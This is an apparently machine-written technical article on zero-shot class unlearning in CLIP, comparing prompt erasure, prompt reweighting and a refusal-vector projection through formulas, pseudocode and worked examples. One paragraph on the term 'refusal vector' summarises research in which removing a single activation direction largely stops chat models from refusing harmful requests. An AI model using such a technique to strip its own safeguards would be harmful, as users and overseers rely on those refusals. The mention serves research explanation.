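# Zero-shot unlearning in vision-language models: prompt erasure, prompt reweighting and projection compared

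## How CLIP labels an image and what it means to make it forget

A vision-language model is a neural network that works with pictures and text together. One of the best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Anyone can turn CLIP into an image classifier by typing a list of labels, with no further training. Zero-shot unlearning aims to make the finished model stop recognising one of those labels, again without retraining it. People usually attempt this by editing the text that CLIP compares pictures with, or by removing part of the vector it produces for each picture.

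### From two encoders to a label

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for a phrase. Each ends in a linear projection, a single matrix multiplication that brings the list to a common length *d*. This puts the resulting lists, called embeddings, in one shared space. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (Haruna, Dauda and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning on three versions of CLIP: ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, where *d* is 512, and the larger ViT-L/14, where it is 768.

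In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both encoders together on about 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying text. At each step they took a batch of pairs, computed the inner product of each picture's embedding with each text's embedding, and adjusted the encoders so that true pairs scored high and false pairs scored low. Training doesn't use classes, which a user defines later by writing labels.

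To do so, the user puts each label into a short phrase, or prompt, such as "a photo of a dog", and runs it through the text encoder. The resulting embeddings, scaled to length one and stacked as rows, form the prompt matrix **W**, with one row per label. This matrix is the whole classifier. For an image *x* with unit-length embedding φ(*x*), the decision rule is

ŷ(*x*) = argmax over *k* of φ(*x*) · **w**ₖ

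where **w**ₖ is the row for label *k*. In words: the image gets the label whose row has the largest inner product with it. Because both vectors have length one, the inner product equals the cosine of the angle between them, 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. This score is the logit for label *k*. Implementations usually multiply it by a constant, 100 in the algorithm that Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing CLIP Memories*, set out. The constant affects how confident the resulting probabilities look and never which label wins.

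The example in OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's announcement of the model, is telling dogs from cats: does "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat" fit the picture better? With invented embeddings of three numbers instead of 512, and a dog picture at (0.96, 0.28, 0), the calculation looks like this:

| Label | Row of W | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (0.80, 0.60, 0) | 0.96 × 0.80 + 0.28 × 0.60 = 0.936 |
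| cat | (0.60, 0.80, 0) | 0.96 × 0.60 + 0.28 × 0.80 = 0.800 |
| car | (0, 0.60, 0.80) | 0.28 × 0.60 = 0.168 |

CLIP gives an image the label with the highest similarity score, which is "dog" in this example. Removing the dog row changes the label to "cat", although the image's embedding stays the same. The rule cannot return "none of these", so every image of a forgotten class gets another label unless the user adds a threshold or a catch-all prompt.

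The forget class is the label to be removed, and the retained classes are those that should work as before. Forget accuracy is the share of forget-class images that still get the forget label, so lower is better. Retained accuracy is the accuracy on everything else, so higher is better. Researchers compute retained accuracy in different ways. Haruna and colleagues take the mean over the retained groups, which gives a group of 1,916 photographs the same weight as one of 4,783. Kravets and Namboodiri (2024), in *Zero-Shot Class Unlearning in CLIP with Synthetic Samples*, also test the edited model on three datasets unrelated to the forget class. This makes sense because a general model should keep its overall ability, which no list of classes covers.

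### What unlearning originally asked for

Machine unlearning began as a way to forget training data rather than labels. *One-Shot Machine Unlearning with Mnemonic Code* (Yamashita, Yamada and Shibata, 2023) traces it to Cao and Yang, who in 2015 asked for a way to remove the influence of certain data points from a model, so that the result would be indistinguishable from a model trained without them. The usual motive is the right to erasure in Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation, which lets people demand that a company delete their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is still disputed whether Article 17 applies to trained models.

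Exact unlearning meets Cao and Yang's demand by construction. The simplest method is to retrain from scratch on the remaining data. Another method takes less computation: split the data before training and train a separate part of the model on each piece, so that a deletion requires retraining only one part. This doesn't help with a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way. Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and changes its parameters to try to bring it close to the retrained one. Some approximate methods have a proof of closeness under stated assumptions. The CLIP edits compared here have no such proof, so the natural check would be to retrain CLIP without the data in question and compare the two models.

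Almost no one has the computing power to run that check. Radford and colleagues trained their largest ResNet, a convolutional network, on 592 V100 graphics processors for 18 days (roughly 10,700 processor-days), and their largest vision transformer on 256 of them for 12 days (roughly 3,100). A large laboratory could pay for one such run, but hardly for one per deletion request.

Even with enough money, outsiders could not retrain CLIP on the same data minus the unwanted pictures, because OpenAI never released the 400 million pairs. Kravets and Namboodiri point out that outsiders cannot tell whether a given picture was in the training set, so they also cannot verify that the model has forgotten it. Identifying every picture of a whole class is even harder. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, OpenAI collected the pairs by searching for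 text that matched about 500,000 queries, with up to 20,000 pairs per query. The pairs were not sorted into classes such as "dog", and a search for that word would miss captions like "Pepper the aussie pup", the example in the diagram that Radford and colleagues use to explain CLIP.

Most community replications of CLIP instead use the open LAION collections, the larger of which has 5.85 billion image-text pairs. These collections can at least be searched for the data to remove, but LAION distributes links rather than images, links stop working over time, and retraining would still take a lot of compute.

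The closest thing to a retrained reference comes from a small-scale experiment. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) trained CLIP from scratch on ImageNet, a labelled collection of a little over a million photographs, leaving out subsets of dogs, vehicles or birds. It compared these models with a CLIP trained on all of ImageNet and then made to unlearn the same subset. Classifiers built on the two kinds of model from a handful of labelled examples performed similarly overall, and the paper concludes that unlearning a subset has a similar effect to training without it. The result is encouraging for the unlearning procedure used, but it is weaker evidence about prompt edits or projections, and the training set was several hundred times smaller than OpenAI's.

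Haruna and colleagues leave out a retrained reference, arguing that their methods involve no retraining. This is a weak reason, because the reference is used to judge the result, whatever method produced it. The real obstacles are the expense of retraining and the missing training data.

Without it, researchers rely on the two accuracies, with zero as the target for the forget class. That target is well founded for an ordinary classifier. Yamashita and colleagues compared a model that had forgotten class 0 with one trained without any images of class 0, and neither gave that label to any test image. But a version of CLIP retrained without dog photographs would still produce an embedding for "a photo of a dog" if the word occurred in other captions. It would also still embed dog pictures, probably near wolves and foxes, and might well label some of them correctly. An edit that forces forget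 accuracy to zero may therefore go further than retraining would.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

CLIP is called a zero-shot classifier because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. In the unlearning literature, "zero-shot" has come to mean two different things.

Kravets and Namboodiri use "zero-shot" for methods that need no real images. They call a method semi-zero-shot if it uses real images of the forget class, and not zero-shot if it also uses real images of the retained classes. Their own method is fully zero-shot by this definition, even though it retrains part of the model. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels until CLIP assigns the target class. They then update selected layers of both encoders on these synthetic images, stopping once accuracy on them falls below a chosen threshold.

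Haruna and colleagues call a method zero-shot if it uses no gradient updates, the step-by-step corrections that make up training. The refusal vector meets this definition, although it needs real photographs sorted into forget and retained groups so that it can compare the groups' average embeddings. Neither of these two methods would meet the other paper's definition.

Labels such as "data-free" are no more reliable. *Selective, Controlled and Domain-Agnostic Unlearning in Pretrained CLIP* (Mishra, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes its approach as free of both training and data, yet this method too synthesises a picture of each forget class by gradient-based optimisation. The description is defensible because the gradients change only the picture, not the model. But the method needs access to the image encoder's internals, which a service that returns only embeddings does not provide.

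*Erasing CLIP Memories*, from the same laboratory, presents Consistent Class Unlearning Projection (CCUP), a method that is zero-shot in both senses. It uses a formula to compute one matrix from the names of the classes to forget and the classes to retain. *Zero-Shot CLIP Class Forgetting via Text-Image Space Adaptation* (Kravets and Namboodiri, 2025) also uses no images, and adapts the shared space. According to Mishra and colleagues, that method uses LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, together with detailed class descriptions written by a language model.

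Other researchers fine-tune CLIP on image collections and do not claim that their methods are zero-shot. The method in *CLIPErase* (2024) needs retained samples because it includes a term that penalises differences between the edited model's predictions on them and the original's. In *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, Zhang et al. (2025) fine-tune on the samples to be forgotten, then on retained ones, and finally recover lost zero-shot ability by averaging the weights of several models (model souping).

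| Method | What it changes | What it needs | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt erasure (Haruna and colleagues) | Prompts | Name of the forget class | None |
| Prompt reweighting (Haruna and colleagues) | Prompts | Names of all classes | None |
| Refusal vector (Haruna and colleagues) | Image embeddings, and prompts to match | Class names; real images sorted into forget and retained | None |
| CCUP (Mishra and colleagues) | Image embeddings | Names of forget and retained classes | None |
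| Text-image space adaptation (Kravets and Namboodiri) | Weights of the shared space | Class names and descriptions | For the add-on matrices |
| Lipschitz unlearning on synthetic images (Kravets and Namboodiri) | Weights in both encoders | Name of the forget class | For the images and the weights |
| Fine-tuning (*CLIPErase*; Zhang et al.) | Weights | Forget and retained images | For the weights |

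Embeddings and weights are less distinct than they appear in the table, because an engineer can often apply a projection to the embeddings by multiplying it into the weights of the encoder's last layer.

### An open vocabulary

An ordinary image classifier has a fixed list of classes and one output for each. Cutting the connections to the "airplane" output prevents the model from predicting "airplane". CLIP has no such outputs to disconnect, because its classes are points in the space of text embeddings. Yamashita and colleagues observe that the number of classes is therefore "virtually infinite".

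Suppose the dog row is gone from the toy classifier above, and the picture is labeled a cat with a score of 0.800. A second user, who doesn't know about the edit, adds the prompt "a photo of a puppy", whose embedding is (0.80, 0.36, 0.48). Its logit is 0.96 × 0.80 + 0.28 × 0.36, or about 0.869, so the classifier again labels the picture as a dog, this time under the name "puppy". A breed name, the word for "dog" in another language, or the original prompt typed in again might have the same effect.

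All of this can be true even when forget accuracy on a fixed list of labels is low. Yamashita and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, using CLIP's text embeddings as labels, and then made it forget "airplane". The error on airplanes rose from 5.5% to 100%, while accuracy on the other classes went from 93.8% to 94.3%. The result shows that editing a network's parameters can make it forget a class even when there is no separate output for that class to remove. But the test used only CIFAR-10's ten labels, which don't include "jet" or "aircraft".

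CLIP's two encoders make forgetting harder. Kravets and Namboodiri found that updating the image encoder alone was not enough to make CLIP forget a class, so they had to change the text encoder too. They worry that a breed such as the Chihuahua may remain in the text encoder after it has been removed from the image encoder.

### Removing information and suppressing an output

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals now called "unlearning". Targeted removal takes the effect of particular training data out of a model, while targeted suppression keeps particular content out of its outputs, whatever its parameters still contain. They had generative models in mind, but the distinction also applies to CLIP. An edit suppresses the label "dog" if CLIP stops assigning it to dog pictures. It removes the information only if no one could still use the embeddings or the weights to identify those pictures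 by other means.

Neither goal guarantees the other. Bogen and colleagues use the image generator CommonCanvas to show that leaving out copyrighted images is not enough to stop a model from producing a character. CommonCanvas's training data contained Mickey Mouse only in people's personal photographs, yet the model can still produce him when prompted with the name. Conversely, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) found in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* that class-unlearning methods often leave the structure of the forgotten class intact in a network's deeper layers, or get much of their effect from shifting constants in the final layer, neither of which forget accuracy detects.

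Bogen and colleagues set a strict standard for removal, which requires retraining without the data or using a procedure with an equivalent guarantee. No method in the table meets it. A looser standard requires only that the class be gone from the embeddings. Projection alters the image embedding, so it may remove some of the class, depending on how much of the class lies along the directions projected out. Prompt erasure and prompt reweighting leave both encoders unchanged, so anyone can recover the original classifier by encoding the original prompts again.

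## Erasing or reweighting the text prompt of a class

The least compute-intensive way to stop CLIP from using a label is to edit the prompt matrix **W** and leave both encoders unchanged. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another model. Here that model is a linear classifier without bias terms (constants that raise or lower a label's score equally for every image). They compute the rows of **W**, which are the classifier's weights, once and store them for reuse with each new image. Prompt erasure and prompt reweighting, as Haruna and colleagues define them, change only these stored rows.

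### The two edits, step by step

Erasure takes one step. If *t* is the forget class and **w**ₜ its row, the user sets

**w**ₜ ← **0**

and classifies as before. The row stays in the table, so the other labels keep their numbers, but its inner product with any image is now 0.

Reweighting first distributes the forget prompt among the other labels. Each retained class *k* gets a share

sₖ = exp(cos(**w**ₜ, **w**ₖ) / τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(cos(**w**ₜ, **w**ⱼ) / τ)

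where the sum runs over the retained classes. This function, a softmax, turns the similarities into positive shares that add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how unequal they are: a small τ gives nearly everything to the label whose prompt is closest to the forget prompt. Each retained row then becomes

**w**ₖ ← normalize(**w**ₖ + α sₖ **w**ₜ)

where α sets how much of the forget prompt goes round in total, and "normalize" scales the result back to length one. Last of all, the forget row becomes zero, as in erasure. Haruna and colleagues use α = 1.0 and τ = 0.07.

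```
erase(W, t):
    W[t] = 0

reweight(W, t, alpha = 1.0, tau = 0.07):
    f = copy of W[t]
    R = all labels except t
    s = softmax over R of (W[k] · f) / tau
    for k in R:
        W[k] = normalize(W[k] + alpha * s[k] * f)
    W[t] = 0
```

If the code zeroes the forget row before copying it, it adds a zero vector to every other row, and the result is the same as plain erasure. Haruna and colleagues attach the condition *k* ≠ *t* to the update but don't state which labels the softmax covers, so a programmer could easily include all of them. The forget prompt, which has a cosine of 1 with itself, would then keep most of the weight. In the example below, this mistake would cut the largest share given to another label from 0.946 to 0.191. If several classes are being forgotten at once, the softmax should exclude all of them, or some of the weight will go to rows that are about to be erased.

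Erasure is reweighting with α = 0. The update then adds nothing, and normalization doesn't change rows that already have length one, so only the zeroing remains. This makes erasure an obvious baseline for reweighting.

### Why erasure always reaches zero

A zero row scores 0 for every image, so the forget class loses whenever at least one retained logit is positive. This holds regardless of what the image shows or how good the model is. Haruna and colleagues report a forget accuracy of exactly 0.00% for erasure on three versions of CLIP, which confirms that the code ran correctly but shows nothing new about CLIP.

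The condition that the logit is positive may not always hold. *CLIPScore* (2021), which proposes grading image captions by their CLIP cosine with the picture, reports no negative cosines in any of four collections, and *Faster Diffusion* (2023) quotes a passage from it that gives the usual range as roughly 0 to 0.4. But most of those captions were written for the pictures they were compared with. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) finds an average cosine close to zero between images and captions from the MSCOCO collection. *CLIPScore* also notes that larger models might behave differently.

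The risk is greatest in software that centres the embeddings. CLIP keeps images and texts in separate regions of the shared space, so some methods subtract the average image embedding from every image and the average text embedding from every text. *ICED* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this before splitting an image embedding into concepts. After centring, the average cosine between images and texts is zero, so negative logits become common. If all the retained logits of an image are negative, the erased class's logit of zero is the highest, and the classifier returns the erased label. If each retained logit were independently negative half the time, this would happen to one image in eight with three retained labels, and almost never with a thousand. Real logits are not independent, but the problem is still more likely with short label lists.

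The remedy is to delete the row or set its logit to minus infinity. In ordinary use the two versions give the same labels. For a fixed list of labels, erasing a class's prompt has the same effect as leaving the class off the list, because the classifier picks the best of the remaining labels either way.

The reported probabilities can still differ. With retained logits of 0.25 and 0.20 and the usual scaling factor of 100, the erased label keeps a probability of about one in a hundred billion. Without the scaling factor, it would keep 29%, which might confuse a user who had been told that the class was removed.

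The equivalence also guarantees that the accuracy of each retained class cannot fall. If the original model labelled a picture correctly, the right label already scored higher than every other, including *t*, and removing *t* doesn't change that. If the model wrongly chose *t*, it now picks the highest-scoring remaining label, which may be the right one, so accuracy can rise.

The same thing happens in ordinary networks, which do have bias terms. In *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) subtracted a constant from the bias of one class and changed nothing else. On CIFAR-10, a constant of 15 lowered accuracy on the forgotten class from 93.2% to zero, while accuracy on the other nine classes rose from 95.53% to 96.14%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 76% to zero on the forgotten class and rose from 76.49%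 to 76.56% on the rest. By the usual two measures this is excellent unlearning, yet the network kept every feature it had learned. Zheng and colleagues present this trick, BiasShift, as a way to expose weak tests, not as an unlearning method. They add that anyone who can read the bias terms will see at once which class is missing, and a row of zeros in **W** is just as easy to spot.

### Three images through both edits

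Suppose the list has three labels, *t* (to be forgotten), *a* and *b*, and there is one image of each class. The prompts of *t* and *a* have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the prompt of *b* has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with each of them. The numbers are invented, but the logits lie within the range that *CLIPScore* gives.

Dividing the cosines by 0.07 gives 12.86 for *a* and 10 for *b*. The exponentials of these numbers have a ratio of 17.4 to 1, so *a* has a share of 0.946 and *b* has a share of 0.054. The new row for *a* is **a** + 0.946 **t**, divided by its length of 1.896. The new row for *b* is **b** + 0.054 **t**, divided by its length of 1.039.

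The new logits can be calculated from the old ones, so no image has to go through the encoder again. For image 1, the new logit for *a* is (0.25 + 0.946 × 0.28) ÷ 1.896, or 0.271. The table lists the logits in the order *t*, *a*, *b*, with the highest in bold.

| Image | Original | After erasure | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, shows *t* | **0.28**, 0.25, 0.20 | 0, **0.25**, 0.20 | 0, **0.271**, 0.207 |
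| 2, shows *a* | **0.26**, 0.25, 0.19 | 0, **0.25**, 0.19 | 0, **0.261**, 0.197 |
| 3, shows *b* | 0.20, 0.19, **0.24** | 0, 0.19, **0.24** | 0, 0.200, **0.242** |

Erasure relabels image 1 as *a*, the runner-up. It also corrects image 2, which the original classifier had misclassified as *t* by a margin of 0.01. Retained accuracy therefore rises from one out of two to both, although the model has learned nothing about *a*. Image 3 keeps its label, and its margin over the runner-up grows from 0.04 to 0.05 because the previous runner-up, *t*, has been removed.

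Reweighting produces the same three labels with different margins. The lead of *a* over *b* grows from 0.05 to 0.064 on image 1 and from 0.06 to 0.065 on image 2, while the lead of *b* over *a* on image 3 shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.042. The score of *a*, the label closest to the forgotten one, therefore rises relative to that of *b* on all three images, including one unrelated to both *a* and the forgotten label.

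### Why adjust the remaining scores at all

If erasure produces the same labels as a more involved method, erasure seems preferable. The argument for the more involved method comes from comparing edited networks with networks that were never trained on the class.

Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, use the name "naive unlearning" for cutting a class's output unit out of the classifier, which is prompt erasure in an older setting. They trained 100 small networks on all of CIFAR-10 and another 100 without the airplanes, then cut the airplane output from the first hundred. The nine remaining scores still showed signs of the training on airplanes. On pictures of airplanes, a nearest-neighbour detector trained to distinguish the two groups using only those scores reached an "advantage" of 0.609, which corresponds to about 80% accuracy, where guessing would give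 50%.

Baumhauer and colleagues' own remedy also edits the final matrix. It replaces each remaining row with a mixture of the old rows, chosen so that the average scores for the forgotten class look less unnaturally low. The detector's advantage fell to 0.146 (about 57% right), and none of the predicted labels changed. Reweighting has the same general form, because each new row is a mixture of an old row and the forget row, but it computes the proportions from the prompts alone. Baumhauer and colleagues compute them from the average scores of labelled pictures, for which ten per class were nearly enough. Wrong proportions reduce accuracy. When they set the forgotten class's average scores to zero, 18.3% of all labels changed and mean accuracy dropped from 69.2% to 65.7%.

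*Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, a later paper by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), gives a more specific reason to favour similar classes. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 without cars mostly classified cars as trucks. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise trucks from a network's truck score alone, then counted how many cars it also accepted. It accepted 90.1% of cars for the networks trained without cars, but 17.1% for networks that had unlearned cars by gradient ascent. An outsider can infer from this gap that cars were once in the training data.

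Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues then ask how to divide a forgotten class's probability among the remaining classes. A simple way is to drop the class and scale up the other probabilities so that they add to 1 again, which is exactly what deleting its prompt does. But retrained networks assign more probability to similar classes than this predicts. The team therefore multiplies each remaining probability by exp(β × similarity to the forgotten class) before rescaling. Setting β = 0 gives plain rescaling, just as setting α = 0 turns reweighting into erasure.

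This is the best available support for the idea behind reweighting, but it is indirect. The tilt is a fine-tuning target used only for pictures of the forgotten class, while the model still trains on pictures of retained classes with their true labels. Reweighting cannot treat the two groups differently, because it changes the rows that every picture is compared with. It is also unknown whether a CLIP model retrained without the class would tilt in the same direction, or by how much.

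### What reweighting can cost

The old row for *a* and the forget prompt *t* are about 26° apart. The new row for *a* lies almost halfway between them, 12.6° from *a* and 13.3° from *t*. The row for *b* has moved by only 2°. In effect, the classifier now chooses between "something between *a* and *t*" and *b*.

This is sometimes what the user wants. A fourth image has logits of 0.27, 0.24 and 0.25 for *t*, *a* and *b*. Erasure assigns it to *b*, while reweighting assigns it to *a*, by 0.261 to 0.255. If the image shows *t*, *a* is arguably the better substitute, but if it shows *b*, reweighting gives the wrong label where erasure would have given the right one.

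Reweighting can also make correct labels wrong. A fifth image shows *b* and has logits of 0.259, 0.257 and 0.260, so both the original classifier and erasure label it correctly. After reweighting, *a* scores 0.2647 and *b* scores 0.2638, so the image is labeled *a*. This happens partly because of the normalization. The new score for *a* adds 0.946 of one logit to another, so dividing by 1.946 would give a weighted average. The code instead divides by the length of the summed vector, which is 1.896 because the two prompt vectors point in slightly different directions. This puts the score for *a* 2.6% above the average, while the score for *b* is 1.5% above its average. Without that difference, the fifth image would still be labeled *b*.

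The bonus is small, but so are the gaps between CLIP's logits. It grows when a label's prompt is mixed with a large share of another prompt that is not very similar to it. When the two prompts are mixed equally, the bonus is 2.6% if their cosine similarity is 0.9 and 8.5% if it is 0.7.

Erasure guarantees that retained classes lose no accuracy, but reweighting does not. This fits the face experiments of Haruna and colleagues, in which erasure did not lower accuracy for any retained group, while reweighting lowered it for young men on all three models.

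Publishing a matrix edited by reweighting can reveal the forget prompt, because reweighting writes that prompt into the other rows. Someone who encodes the original prompts for *a* and *b* can compare them with the edited rows. The forget prompt lies in the plane through the old and new rows of *a* and in the plane through the old and new rows of *b*. These planes meet in a single line, which gives the prompt's direction exactly. Erasure avoids this because it leaves only a blank where the prompt was.

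### Gradient ascent and fine-tuning as analogies

Haruna and colleagues call erasure the zero-shot analogue of gradient ascent, and reweighting the analogue of fine-tuning on retained data. Gradient ascent and fine-tuning both change a network's weights. Gradient ascent adjusts them to increase the error on images of the forget class, while fine-tuning continues normal training without that class, in the hope that the model forgets it.

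Their citations don't quite match these descriptions. For gradient ascent they cite Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, whose published code contains two other methods, retraining on altered data and removing what the network learned from particular batches. For fine-tuning they cite Warnecke and colleagues, but *Machine Unlearning* (2023), a survey, describes that work as closed-form parameter updates. Zhang et al. also cite Warnecke for fine-tuning, so this seems to be common practice in the field.

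Zhang et al. and Lin et al. both applied the real methods to the version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, with CIFAR-10's "airplane" as the forget class. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| | Airplane | Rest of CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang et al.: original | 81.3 | 70.4 | 59.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 14.2 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 0.0 | 92.6 | 0.3 |
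| Lin and colleagues: original | 54.1 | 66.6 | 53.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.9 | 27.0 | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 22.4 | 63.3 | 0.0 |

The two papers report very different starting accuracies for the same model and class, presumably because they set up the zero-shot classifier differently, so rows from one shouldn't be compared with rows from the other. The papers agree that either method reduced CLIP to about chance accuracy on ImageNet's thousand classes.

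Haruna and colleagues describe erasure as "maximally aggressive", like gradient ascent. That fits its effect on the forgotten label, whose accuracy drops to zero at once, but not its effect on anything else. Erasing the airplane prompt would reduce airplane accuracy to zero, while accuracy on the rest of CIFAR-10 would stay the same or improve. ImageNet accuracy would not change, because a user who classifies ImageNet pictures builds a separate matrix from the same unmodified encoders. Gradient ascent has the same aim, but it severely reduced accuracy on the other classes and, in the runs by Lin and colleagues, did not bring airplane accuracy to zero.

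The comparison with fine-tuning is somewhat more accurate for results. Networks retrained without cars classify them as a similar class, and reweighting pushes pictures of a forgotten class toward a similar one. In the car experiment of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, a fine-tuning baseline also assigned cars to a similar class, at a rate of 76.7%, compared with 90.1% for retraining and 17.1% for gradient ascent.

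But the mechanism is different. Zheng and colleagues show how continued training affects a class that never appears in the data. Each step raises the bias of class *k* in proportion to 1 − pₖ if *k* is the right answer and lowers it in proportion to pₖ if it isn't, where pₖ is the probability that the network gives to *k*. An absent class is never the right answer, so its bias only goes down. Fine-tuning on retained data thus suppresses the missing class, which resembles erasure more than reweighting because no step adds the missing class's prompt to its neighbours.

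Fine-tuning also trains the model on images. In the runs by Zhang et al., accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 classes rose from 70.4% to 92.6%, probably because the model adapted to that kind of image. Reweighting uses no images, so it can raise retained accuracy only by moving the boundaries between labels, which may improve accuracy for one label and reduce it for another.

### When to use them, and how to set α and τ

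Both edits make sense when the operator controls a closed list of labels and users see only the predicted label. For example, a photo service that sorts uploads into fifty fixed categories can stop tagging one of them by deleting its prompt, which requires no training and is easy to reverse. Neither edit suits a service that returns embeddings or lets users type their own labels, since neither of these features uses the edited rows.

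Even with a closed list, the operator has to decide what should happen to the forgotten pictures. Requiring a minimum score may not catch them. In the worked example, erasure leaves image 1, which shows *t*, and image 2, which shows *a*, with the same score of 0.25 for *a*, so no threshold on that score can separate them. *Black-Box Forgetting* (2024) instead tunes CLIP's prompts, without access to gradients, so that the model's confidence on forget-class pictures spreads as evenly as possible over the labels. A threshold would probably catch evenly spread confidence more easily, but this method requires a search for suitable prompts, while erasure needs only a single assignment.

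Haruna and colleagues recommend erasure over reweighting when the law requires complete forgetting, because both reduce accuracy on the forgotten group to zero and erasure disturbs the retained groups less. This ranking is sound, but it is doubtful as legal advice. Erasure only shortens the list of classes the model can choose from, which does little for a person who demands the deletion of their data.

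For anyone who still wants to use reweighting, a useful first step is to print the cosines between the forget prompt and the retained prompts, along with the resulting shares, because the effect of τ depends on how far apart those cosines are. At τ = 0.07, a gap of 0.2 gives the closer label 17 times the share of the other. A gap of 0.05 gives it twice the share, and at a gap of 0.01 the shares are almost equal. The shares also depend on the length of the list. With 999 retained labels, one at a cosine of 0.9 and the rest at 0.7, the closest label would get a share of only 1.7%, and reweighting would be hard to distinguish from erasure. Haruna and colleagues used four labels. They report neither the cosines between their prompts nor results for other values of α and τ, so their settings are only a starting point for other lists.

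If α is too large, the labels become indistinguishable, because every row with a noticeable share turns towards the forget prompt as α grows. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues had a parameter, β, that was easier to set. They used 10 throughout and found that results varied little as long as they avoided extreme values. They also proved that any positive β up to somewhat beyond the ideal value brings the outputs closer to those of a retrained network, but their proof relies on the exponential form of the tilt and doesn't cover α.

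Forget accuracy can't guide the choice of α and τ, because it is zero at every setting as long as some retained logit is positive. They have to be chosen using labelled pictures of the retained classes. A reasonable sweep would try α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, and τ at a few values between 0.01 and 0.2. It would record the accuracy of each retained class separately, since the average can rise while one class gets much worse. It should also count the pictures that the original model did not label *t* and that now have a new label. Erasure changes none of these labels, so every such change comes from reweighting. The reported accuracies should come from a second set of pictures that was not used to choose the settings. An operator who has no labelled pictures can't measure these accuracies and should leave α at 0.

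## Removing a direction from the image embeddings

The refusal vector, the third method Haruna and colleagues tested, changes the image embeddings, which both prompt edits leave unchanged. It estimates a direction along which images of the forget class differ from other images, then subtracts that direction from every image's embedding.

The term "refusal vector" comes from work on language models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed one direction from chat models' internal activations, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has since found distinct directions for different categories of refusal. CLIP's "refusal vector" shares only the method, subtracting one average from another, because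 CLIP doesn't refuse anything.

### From labelled pictures to an edited embedding

The user collects labelled pictures, encodes them and scales each embedding to length one. If μ_f is the average embedding of the forget class and μ_r the average of the retained pictures, the refusal vector is

**v** = (μ_f − μ_r) ÷ ‖μ_f − μ_r‖

where ‖·‖ means length. For an image embedding **x**, the number **x** · **v** measures how far the picture lies along this direction. The edit subtracts some or all of it:

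**x** ← normalize(**x** − λ (**x** · **v**) **v**)

At λ = 1 nothing is left along **v**. Haruna and colleagues apply the same projection to the rows of **W** "for consistency".

```
fit(F, R):                       # forget and retained image embeddings
    v = mean(F) - mean(R)
    return v / length(v)

edit(X, v, lam = 1.0):           # X: images, or the rows of W
    for each row x of X:
        x = normalize(x - lam * (x · v) * v)
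```

The labelled pictures are needed only for fitting. After that, each new image takes one inner product and one subtraction.

Scaling **v** to length one is essential because **v** appears twice in the formula, so the strength of the removal is multiplied by the square of its length. Haruna and colleagues report a cosine of 0.929 between the means μ_f and μ_r, but not the lengths of the means. If we assume each has a length of 0.7, the unscaled difference has a length of 0.26, and code that skipped the scaling would run at a strength of 0.07 instead of 1.

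The choice of retained pictures determines what **v** represents. Haruna and colleagues made CLIP forget young women, with young men, old women and old men as the retained classes. Of the 9,631 retained test pictures, 80% show men, so **v** points largely from men to women. Suppose each group's mean is a common point plus one shift for gender and one for age, and the two shifts are perpendicular. The reported cosines between the group means then imply that gender makes up about five sixths of **v**'s squared length if every picture counts equally, or two thirds if every group does. Haruna and colleagues don't say which average they used. Subtracting **v** should hurt the male classes most. On all three models, both male classes did lose accuracy, and old women did not.

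Haruna and colleagues probably computed **v** on the same pictures they tested it on. They define the forget set as the 10,331 test pictures of young women, evaluate only on the test split, and mention no other split for fitting. The overlap should matter little with this many pictures. The average of *n* unit vectors has an expected squared error of (1 − *m*²)/*n*, where *m* is the length of the true mean. If *m* is again 0.7, **v** would be about 2° off. The error would grow to about 40° with twenty pictures on each side, so anyone working from a small collection should test on separate pictures.

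### What the strength λ does

It seems natural that a larger λ should remove more of the class. When the edit applies to both images and prompts, this is true only up to λ = 1. Multiplying out the edited vectors, before rescaling, gives

(**x** − λ(**x**·**v**)**v**) · (**w** − λ(**w**·**v**)**v**) = **x**·**w** − (2λ − λ²)(**x**·**v**)(**w**·**v**)

In the inner product of the edited image and the edited prompt, each of the two corrections subtracts λ(**x**·**v**)(**w**·**v**), and their product adds back λ²(**x**·**v**)(**w**·**v**) because **v**·**v** = 1. Replacing **w** with **x** gives the squared length of the edited image, 1 − (2λ − λ²)(**x**·**v**)², and the squared length of an edited prompt has the same form. The inner products, the lengths and the final logits therefore depend on λ only through 2λ − λ².

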